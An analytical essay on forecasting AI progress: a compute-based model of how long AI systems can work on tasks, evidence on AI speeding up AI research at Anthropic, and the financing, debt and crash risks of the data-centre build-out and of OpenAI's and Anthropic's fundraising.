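Whitfill and colleagues divide a company's research compute into training compute, *C*, which produces the finished models, and experimental compute, *E*, which researchers use to try out methods. *A* is the gain from better methods, so *A* × *C* is effective training compute. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, *A* × *C*.
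2. Methods improve faster when researchers run more experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing at a fixed multiple of its rate, λ/β.
3. Companies increase *C* and *E* together, so both grow as fast as total research compute.
4. The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so the effect of compute on the time horizon must have been steady too.

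Together these give:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. In the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β in one of their calculations, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. These rates are logarithmic, so compute that quadruples each year grows twice as fast as compute that doubles each year.

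The table applies those values, starting from a 16-hour time horizon and taking a month of work as 167 hours.

| Yearly growth of research compute | Time horizon doubles every | Years until month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 7 months | 2 |
| Twofold | 14 months | 4 |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending, better chips) | 28 months | 8 |

In this model, AI would still become able to do month-long tasks even if spending stopped growing, but with a delay of about six years.

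The fourth step of the derivation has become less secure since the paper appeared. It requires each tenfold increase in the time horizon to take the same multiple of effective compute, but Fithian's results suggest that some increases took a much smaller multiple than others. In METR's revised figures, the time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, while the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 with no comparable speedup. Companies were moving compute into reinforcement learning during those years, which may have given them a one-time boost.

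### The test on Llama and Qwen

Time horizon and training compute could grow steadily together without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size, but their developers trained them with nearly the same methods, so differences in time horizon should come from training compute alone. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for each family.

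A single shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation among 30 data points (R² of 0.906). But the points levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between text and model size changed from one model to the next. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, the share rose to about 95% (R² of 0.949).

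This is thin support for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s. It comes from two families of models, Qwen and Llama. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also checks whether more training compute lengthens the time horizon, but not whether more experiments produce better methods, and that second link accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect.

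Some levelling off remained even after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the trend line to curve, the fit rose to 0.972 and the expected delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. If each increase in compute does achieve less than the one before, their main forecast is too optimistic about progress during a slowdown.

### The delays under OpenAI's projection

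The model projects future compute from OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection is based on the assumptions that chips keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate and that compute after 2030 keeps growing at the rate of the forecast's last year. OpenAI's compute then grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, after which growth slows. In the model, this slowdown delays 50% reliability on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% reliability by seven years.

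Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown. If the time horizon grows at its usual pace for three years and at half that pace from then on, a milestone that was four years away takes five, since the last year's progress now takes two. One that was six years away takes nine. Milestones due in the first three years arrive on time. Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay, just as requiring longer tasks does, because the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. In September 2026 the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours and a 50% time horizon of more than 16 hours, a gap of about 17 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

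OpenAI has so far bought compute about as fast as the projection implied. Its spending was on course to roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Compute normally gets cheaper each year, but the price of renting it rose in 2026, so OpenAI's compute probably grew three- to fourfold. That is close to its annual growth rate between 2018 and 2025. The forecast can't be tested yet, because it doesn't predict a slowdown until about 2028.

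A slowdown around then looks likely. Two more years of tripling would take OpenAI's bill to $450 billion in 2028, but a headline in The Information put the company's computing costs at $350 billion. The largest data centres are also planned to grow more slowly than they have since 2024, and Nesov forecast that growth would slow sharply after 2028.

But a slowdown at OpenAI alone might not delay the milestones, because they depend on the longest time horizon reached by any company's model. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than OpenAI's.

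### If researchers matter as well as compute

The forecast treats compute as the only thing that limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers matter too, with about twice the weight of experimental compute, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute, and because training compute matters as much as before.

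AI systems that do research could multiply far faster than human researchers. People who expect AI to automate its own development argue that it could keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips, and that each improvement would produce a better AI researcher. The extreme case is a "software-only singularity", in which this loop speeds up without any growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules this out.

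The version of their model that includes researchers can show how much extra labour would make up for a flat budget. In the table, spending stays the same and chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in research labour | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| None | 41 months |
| 1.6-fold, OpenAI's past hiring | 25 months |
| 3-fold | 16 months |
| 13-fold | 9 months |
| 30-fold | 7 months |

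A 13-fold increase is conceivable, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI ability fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget could run 13 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year, and progress would continue at nearly its old pace even if spending did not grow. If prices fell only threefold a year, as they have for some competition mathematics, the time horizon would double every 16 months.

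Both figures depend on AI being able to do a researcher's whole job. They also come from an equation in which more researchers can always make up for fewer experiments, but in practice the extra researchers may have to wait for the same chips.

Wiblin thinks that is a serious possibility. He suspects that Anthropic regards compute as much more important to its research than the number of staff, and the company's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. One AI researcher told him that some work that took a doctoral student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. That productivity gain of roughly 365-fold only kept the field moving at about the same speed. Neither example proves that researchers are unimportant. Progress might have slowed badly without the extra people and better tools, because the remaining problems were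 harder.

AI could also speed up the code that runs on the chips. Tom's Hardware reports an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A company's real code is presumably much better optimised already, but any speedup would let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

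### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's evidence does not fully support all of its published claims about its own speed-up. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer produced eight times as much code as before, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also had AI compare research directions that Mythos proposed with those its staff had taken. The AI judged Mythos's ideas better in 64% of cases where the staff thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).

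METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That finding rests mainly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Naam notes that a rise of about five points on a similar public index has coincided with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that still holds, an index that rises twice as fast means a time horizon that doubles twice as often.

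METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This counts against Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can double only if research compute starts growing twice as fast. It doesn't refute the model, because training may be only about a tenth of research compute and Anthropic has been buying chips extraordinarily fast. Some of the acceleration METR credits to AI could come from having far more compute for experiments, which would fit Imas and Garicano's finding about spending.

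Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the public debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

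It has become harder to believe Wiblin's suggestion in July that Mythos had jumped ahead simply because it was much larger than earlier models, and that progress had already returned to normal. METR's figures include newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, and Zvi points out that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Informal polls of Anthropic's own staff are much less useful. Staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

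METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that does not rely on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for adjusting a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a few months' improvement in AI. But the task had an obvious measure of success, and participants did not have to decide what to work on.

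AI has done much worse on work that calls for judgement. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

METR has also compared the cost of AI and human research, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained only about 1% and 1.5%, and people were cheaper once the budget passed a point no higher than $3,300. Spending more on these models therefore added little, though newer ones may do better.

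AI already makes researchers faster, but it can't yet replace them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish reports METR's view that AI can't make the most important contributions to training on its own. The twofold speed-up also happened while Anthropic's compute was growing quickly, so it is poor evidence of what would happen on a flat budget. If AI doubled whatever pace the compute allowed, the time horizon would double every 14 months under a spending freeze, instead of every 28. That would be half as fast as between 2019 and 2025.

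A freeze would slow progress much less if AI could do all of the work of AI research first. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that judgement. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, about when it projected its compute growth would slow. If that system is several years late, delays like those Whitfill and colleagues calculated become much more likely.

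## The data-centre build-out and who finances it

Whether compute keeps growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic want depends on who will pay for the data centres. Both rent most of their capacity from larger companies, which now borrow to build it. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) of Columbia Business School added up the projects that developers had planned in the United States. His September draft estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion and that investment from 2025 to 2032 would total $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year.

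In October he lowered the total to just under $9 trillion, for 188 gigawatts of new capacity. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the new version accounts for projects that developers will cancel or shrink. Under the same GDP forecast, $9 trillion is about 3.2% of GDP a year.

### Compared with earlier booms

No earlier American building boom took as large a yearly share of the economy as the data-centre build-out. The table's figure for electrification comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's first draft, written in March. The figures for the other past booms come from accounts of his later work in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) and CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The last column is the yearly share multiplied by the number of years.

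| Boom | Share of US GDP each year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% | 46% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.1% | 20% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | Just over 1% | About 9% |
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (forecast) | 3.2% | 26% |

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the AI build-out is also larger than the canal boom. The historical figures are rough, and he cut his estimate for highways from 1.6% to 1.1% between March and September, but none of his revisions brings a past boom close to 3%.

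Railways took a smaller share of the economy each year than AI is forecast to take, but the spending lasted two decades, so their total share was much larger than AI's would be by 2032. Investors have therefore financed something larger before, though never so quickly. AI's record is also still only a forecast, and AI currently takes slightly less of the economy than the railways did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies at $670 billion, or about 2% of GDP. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated 1.8% for 2026 and expected 2.8% in 2028, according to Forbes BiH's *Ulaganja u izgradnju data centara dostići će neslućene razmjere*.

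Shares of GDP are a better measure of how much a country was willing to give up than dollar totals, which make AI look far bigger next to earlier projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and the Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, or a little over $300 billion today. Five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to invest $801 billion in 2026, enough to match the Manhattan Project every 16 days and Apollo in less than five months. Indiana Public Media's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) puts the whole railway boom at only $173 billion in today's dollars, about half of Apollo, because the economy of the 1880s was so small.

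### What one campus has to earn

About two-thirds of the $41 billion goes on computing equipment and one-third on buildings and power supply. The assumptions behind a Goldman Sachs forecast give nearly the same cost. Goldman assumes that each of Nvidia's next AI chips costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt can run about 280,000 of these chips, which cost $22 billion. The building adds $15 billion and the power supply $2.5 billion, for a total of about $40 billion.

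Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the structures last twenty, and the owner wants a return of 10% a year. The owner then needs the same yearly income as a bank would charge to repay a loan at 10% over the life of each asset:

yearly income = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

where *r* is the return and *n* the number of years. The equipment, at $27.3 billion, has to bring in $7.2 billion a year, and the structures, at $13.7 billion, have to bring in $1.6 billion. The campus must therefore earn about $8.8 billion a year before its owner has paid for any electricity, staff or repairs. More than four-fifths of that pays for equipment that will be worthless in five years.

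The next table shows how much the results depend on the life of the equipment. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, including those of the AI company that sells the finished service.

| Life of the equipment | Income needed a year | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a one-third margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.6 billion | $25.2 billion | $37.8 billion |
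| 5 years | $8.8 billion | $17.6 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 6 years | $7.9 billion | $15.8 billion | $23.6 billion |
| 8 years | $6.7 billion | $13.5 billion | $20.2 billion |

A small shortfall in revenue would wipe out the owner's return. In the five-year case with a 50% margin, the campus takes in $17.6 billion and spends half of it on running costs. If revenue were 15% lower and running costs stayed the same, the owner would recover the $41 billion but earn nothing on it. The owner would still keep the chips running, because revenue would cover the running costs unless it fell by more than half.

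### What the whole industry has to earn

In his October version, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 10% return would require $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once the capacity built by 2032 is fully in use. He assumes a 50% margin and a six-year life for the equipment. (Applying the six-year row above to $9 trillion of investment gives about $3.5 trillion.) The required revenue rises to $5.38 trillion with a one-third margin, and to $5.7 trillion with equipment that lasts three years.

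Other estimates are hard to compare with this one because they measure different things. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI will need a market of $6 trillion by 2031, according to Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …*, though that figure may be global. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that maintaining the present level of investment would require about $2 trillion a year for the major AI companies by the early 2030s. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, called that "very unlikely" in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

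*AI's $1.5T Question*, by the investor dcahn, uses a much simpler calculation. It takes the yearly rate of Nvidia's data-centre sales, doubles it to cover everything else in a data centre, and doubles it again for a 50% margin. By this calculation, one year's investment has to bring in $1.5 trillion over its lifetime. If the industry kept investing the same amount every year, it would eventually need about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year, which is not far from Brown's figure. Van Nieuwerburgh and Bain arrive at higher figures because they expect much more building.

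In September, when Van Nieuwerburgh put the requirement at $3.7 trillion, he calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of around $100 billion would need to grow by roughly 80% a year to meet it. This somewhat overstates the growth needed, because the same data centres also run Meta's advertising and other companies' software, and a good part of the income they need will come from those customers.

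The size of the sum, $3.55 trillion, is still a problem. The Wall Street Journal calculated that Americans would be spending 9% of GDP on AI in 2032, as much as they spend on food. Customers in other countries will pay some of it, since American data centres serve the whole world, and the sum is only about 3% of the world's current output. If Americans paid it all, it would equal about a seventh of the country's wages. AI might earn that much if it could do a large part of people's intellectual work, but probably never would if it only helped them write code and draft letters.

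The investment therefore makes sense mainly as a bet that AI will get much closer to human level before the chips wear out. Talking Points Memo adds that prices will probably fall and that new competitors may arrive with less debt. If the price of a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, revenue will stay level only if customers buy 13 times as much of it each year or keep moving to new, more expensive abilities.

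### From cash flow to debt

Until 2025 the hyperscalers could pay for all this from operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in after ordinary costs. The Irish Times gives the totals for the five companies.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Expenditure as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $252 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $603 billion | 69% |
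| 2026 (forecast) | $801 billion | $708 billion | 113% |

The five hyperscalers' cash flow grew by 17% in the last year, while their spending nearly doubled. Oracle's spending will exceed its cash flow by 138% and Amazon's by 36%, while Meta's will roughly match it. Alphabet and Microsoft should spend slightly less than their cash flow over the year, although Alphabet overspent in the third quarter. Together, the five will spend $93 billion more than their cash flow, which they can easily borrow. The gap will probably widen in 2027, when Capital Economics expects hyperscalers to spend $1 trillion. If cash flow grew by another 17%, the gap would be about $170 billion.

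These figures leave out much of the debt, because other companies increasingly own the buildings. Meta, for example, was at first the sole owner of its Hyperion site in Louisiana, a project of about 2 gigawatts and $30 billion, and then sold 80% of it. Under such a deal, a separate company owns the site and borrows most of the money to build it. The hyperscaler rents the finished building, and the rent repays the lenders. At $41 billion a gigawatt, a complete 2-gigawatt campus would cost $82 billion, so the $30 billion presumably covers buildings and power but few of the chips.

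Lenders accept these arrangements because the tenant is a hyperscaler, one of the safest companies in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not borrow on this scale alone. They rent capacity from the hyperscaler, so lenders in effect finance their data centres on the strength of its credit.

The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the hyperscalers would need about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. About $1.15 trillion would be debt: $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from bundles of loans resold to investors. Data-centre developers have already raised at least $1.3 trillion of debt, according to a figure cited by Forbes BiH. The investment firm Apollo estimated in May that AI accounted for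 about half of all bonds issued by companies with good credit so far in 2026, according to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force*.

The move to debt allows more spending on data centres, but it also makes funding more sensitive to doubts about whether AI will pay off. Shareholders can accept a high risk of failure if success would make them rich. A hypothetical shareholder who would get back ten times their money if a project succeeded, and nothing if it failed, breaks even on average with a one-in-ten chance of success. A lender who earns 7% and would lose everything in a default breaks even only if the chance of default is about 6.5%. Lenders may therefore stop funding AI while shareholders still consider it an excellent gamble.

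Borrowing also magnifies losses. Van Nieuwerburgh told Forbes that a 10% fall in the value of data centres would wipe out the owners' share and start to endanger the debt. That applies only where owners have borrowed at least 90% of the value, and he says 70–80% is usual for buildings and power supply. If a $100 million building carries $75 million of debt, the owners' share is $25 million, and a 10% fall in the building's value would cost them $10 million, or 40% of their share.

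Many investors may not know how exposed they are to AI. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, an institution might own technology shares, a stake in an infrastructure fund and some private loans, and treat them as separate risks. All three could lose value together if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

### Signs of strain and of strength

Several large projects ran into trouble in 2026. At Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's partners had planned to add almost a gigawatt to a 1.2-gigawatt site. The expansion fell through even though they had drawn up the paperwork and secured the money, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). The original site still serves OpenAI, but it may not have full power until mid-2027, over a year late.

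In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply one of Oracle's projects. Oracle responded by declaring force majeure, which protects a company when events outside its control stop it from meeting a contract. The Week's *Data centers* describes other delays over permits, turbines and a lack of workers. It also reports that first-time developers are building almost half of the planned American capacity. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of the planned capacity may get built in the near term.

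Those problems are mostly shortages of power and permission, which money can't quickly solve, but they still cast doubt on Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast. The International Energy Agency expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The October version of his forecast has the United States alone adding 188 gigawatts by 2032. Even if three-quarters of the world's new capacity went to the United States, it would have added only 90 gigawatts by 2030 and would need another 98 in the next two years. A smaller build-out would cost less and need less revenue, but developers with half-finished sites would owe interest without receiving any rent.

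Politics could slow building further. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' wins in the November midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. According to Indiana Public Media, an analysis of census data by the news service Stateline found that the yearly value of new data-centre construction had risen by $48 billion since 2024, while that of new homes had fallen by $29 billion. That shift may make the industry harder to defend. Some states are also reconsidering their tax exemptions for data centres.

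Wall Street analysts and investors generally expect growth in AI investment to slow before long. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo told clients that most investors expected AI investment to slow meaningfully in 2028, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics expected hyperscalers' spending to grow more slowly as early as 2027, but thought more expensive loans and scarce equipment were unlikely to derail the boom while finance remained available. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics thinks investors will keep investing for another couple of years and is less sure what will happen after that.

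Funders show little sign yet of withdrawing. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that four of the hyperscalers invested $131 billion in data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Chip rents were still rising in August, which suggests that customers wanted more capacity than the industry had. Epoch AI concluded that month that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the frontier. In *Financing the AI boom* in January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. They were more worried about share prices, which had risen much further than prices in the debt market seemed to justify.

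However, today's high rents are a poor guide to rents in 2030, because so much capacity will open at about the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same point about the current shortage and adds that financial distress is not necessarily close. The evidence fits slower growth from 2027 or 2028 better than a sudden stop.

### A fall in share prices and a fall in investment

Companies can keep building while their share prices collapse. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, yet its capital expenditure rose from $19 billion to $32 billion that year. The hyperscalers can ignore the market for a while because most of their money comes from customers. Without any borrowing, they could still invest $708 billion a year if they put all their cash flow into data centres. That is 12% less than in 2026 and far more than in 2025.

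That estimate is generous, because the companies also pay dividends and buy back shares out of the same cash, and some of that cash comes from AI customers who might themselves run out of money. Developers who build with borrowed money would stop first. Managers at the largest companies could also decide that the investment no longer made sense, but without such a decision, a loss of credit would not bring those companies' spending back to its level of a few years ago.

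People cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar their shares lose. Josh Bivens, chief economist at the Economic Policy Institute, calculates that a $10 trillion loss would reduce consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He argues that this would be much milder than the 2008 crash, because half of the loss then was in housing, which affects spending at least twice as strongly as a loss in shares.

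Lower investment would reduce GDP directly. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% cut in AI spending would take about 0.1% off growth. The effect is small partly because the United States imports many of the chips, so some of the lost sales would be Taiwan's and South Korea's. If the effect grew in proportion, halving AI investment would reduce GDP by around 0.5%. A crash that did both would probably cause a recession, or come close to one, without being large enough on its own to repeat 2008. Bivens also thinks the financing of AI is less fragile than that of housing was. Van Nieuwerburgh is less confident, and says the separate companies that hold the debt remind him somewhat of the subprime mortgage crisis.

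### What a crash would leave behind

After earlier busts, new companies could use the infrastructure that had already been built. American railway construction collapsed after the panic of 1873, but the existing lines kept running, and construction reached a new peak in the 1880s. The fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s lasted for decades, so internet companies could later buy capacity cheaply from owners who had gone bankrupt.

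Much less of an AI data centre would last. If equipment loses its value evenly over five years and structures over twenty, a $41 billion campus is worth $29 billion after two years and $10 billion after five, all of it in buildings and power supply. Chicago Booth notes that faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years, and that nobody knows what a used one will be worth. Displaced chips can still be useful, and in 2026 rents rose even for the old A100s, but that was during a shortage. In a glut, the oldest chips might not earn enough to cover their electricity.

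Even so, AI researchers would not lose their computers all at once. Suppose the industry has doubled its purchases of compute every year, each chip lasts exactly five years, and nobody buys another chip after the crash. Most of the chips in use at the time of the crash would then be very new.

| Years after the crash | Share of the original compute still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 90% |
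| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 0% |

Most of the world's compute would keep running for about three years, and researchers could probably rent it for much less. That could be enough time for significant progress, because methods would keep improving, though more slowly, and a company that still had money could run more experiments per dollar. Training the largest models would suffer more, because it needs the newest chips in one place.

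The buildings and grid connections would also make a recovery cheaper and quicker. Refilling an existing campus with new equipment costs about $27 billion a gigawatt, compared with $41 billion for a new one, and the owner doesn't have to wait for permits or a power line. A second boom could therefore start from a higher level than the first. Whether investors wanted one would depend on why the first had ended. If they had only built too early, they might return within a few years, as railway investors did. Lower building costs would not bring them back if they had decided that AI would never do more than the easy part of people's work.

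### Whether governments would step in

Rivalry with Japan was one reason the American and British governments funded AI in the 1980s. If private money ran out, rivalry between the United States and China could lead governments to fund it too. Governments have already put large sums into the chip industry because of that rivalry.

| Programme | Year announced | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
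| American CHIPS and Science Act | 2022 | $39 billion in manufacturing grants | Chip factories |
| China's third national chip fund | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Japan's AI and chip plan | 2024 | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Chips and AI |
| European AI gigafactory fund | 2025 | €20 billion ($21 billion) | Up to five large AI data centres |

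The four add up to about $170 billion over several years, and only a small part of that is for training AI. The five hyperscalers spend more than $170 billion in three months. The American figure leaves out a tax credit for chip factories. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, America's biggest technology companies account for most of the money going into data centres worldwide in 2026, with $670 billion of a total of nearly $1 trillion. That leaves about $300 billion for every other company and government together.

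To replace the hyperscalers completely, the US government would have to spend almost as much each year as it does on defence. Congress seems very unlikely to do that for an industry whose data centres many voters oppose. Keeping just one leading project going would take far less money. The CHIPS Act grants would nearly pay for a one-gigawatt campus. Nesov estimated that the largest training system in 2028 would cost $140 billion. That is under 0.5% of American GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. The $770 billion he estimated for a 2030 system would be much harder for any government to justify, unless it thought a rival was about to build one.

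American officials have so far been willing to help particular companies but not to promise a rescue. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Three months later OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because if one company failed, others would take its place. That reasoning doesn't apply to a crash that hits all the leading American companies at once, and if a Chinese programme continued after such a crash, any president would be under pressure to reconsider a bailout.

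Public money also arrives slowly. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, and TSMC did not get a final contract for its grant until November 2024. An AI company that lost its investors could not wait two years for public money, so one of the richer hyperscalers would probably buy it first.

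## OpenAI and Anthropic: whether unfinished AI can pay for the next stage

In August 2018 six technology investors told a conference in Prague that private investors would not pay for human-level AI. According to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*, investors like them wanted a profit within five to ten years, and human-level AI was too far off for that. One of the six thought even companies like Google and IBM would find the wait too long. The investors called on governments to fund the early research, so that private investors could take over once the goal was near.

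Investors have since put more than $100 billion each into OpenAI and Anthropic, which both set out to build human-level AI. The panel was right about what investors want, but did not expect a company to earn large sums from AI below human level.

### How OpenAI found the money

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing, more than donors would give, so they set up a company that could take investment and pay investors limited profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that.

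The new company had nothing to sell, and in May 2019 Altman told an interviewer that he had no idea how it would make money. He had promised investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Investors who relied on that promise would get nothing until OpenAI reached its goal. The Prague panel had said investors would refuse such an arrangement.

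OpenAI soon found an easier way to raise money. It began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors then offered it far more money.

| When | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million received | None (donations) |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Not published |
| January 2023 | About $10 billion from Microsoft | Not published |
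| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |

Marian Gazdik, one of the Prague investors, had compared investors to sheep that wait for somebody else to make the first big move. Microsoft made that move, and the others followed once there were sales. Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue* (2025) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $5.5 billion in 2024, when it lost $5 billion, and at $10 billion by June 2025. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than what the company actually collected over the past year. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its structure again and removed the limit on profits.

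Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, it put its valuation at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That November it sold shares in the largest public offering on record, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its earliest backers could therefore take a profit after five years, within the Prague panel's limit.

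### When a model pays for its successor

A laboratory pays once to develop a model, then charges customers to use it. Each sale brings in more than the cost of running the model. Sales last until customers prefer a newer model, from the same laboratory or a rival. By then the laboratory must have paid to develop a successor, which usually costs more.

Two ratios decide whether the first model can pay for the second. The payback is what a model earns over its life, after running costs, divided by what it cost to develop. The cost multiple is the successor's development cost divided by the model's own. The laboratory needs no new capital if

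payback ≥ cost multiple

In this invented example, the first model costs $1 billion and each successor costs three times as much as the model before it. One laboratory has a payback of 4 and the other a payback of 2. The amounts left over are net of the successor's cost.

| Model | Development cost | Earned at a payback of 4 | Left over | Earned at a payback of 2 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
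| First | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| Second | $3 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | −$3 billion |
| Third | $9 billion | $36 billion | $9 billion | $18 billion | −$9 billion |
| Fourth | $27 billion | $108 billion | $27 billion | $54 billion | −$27 billion |

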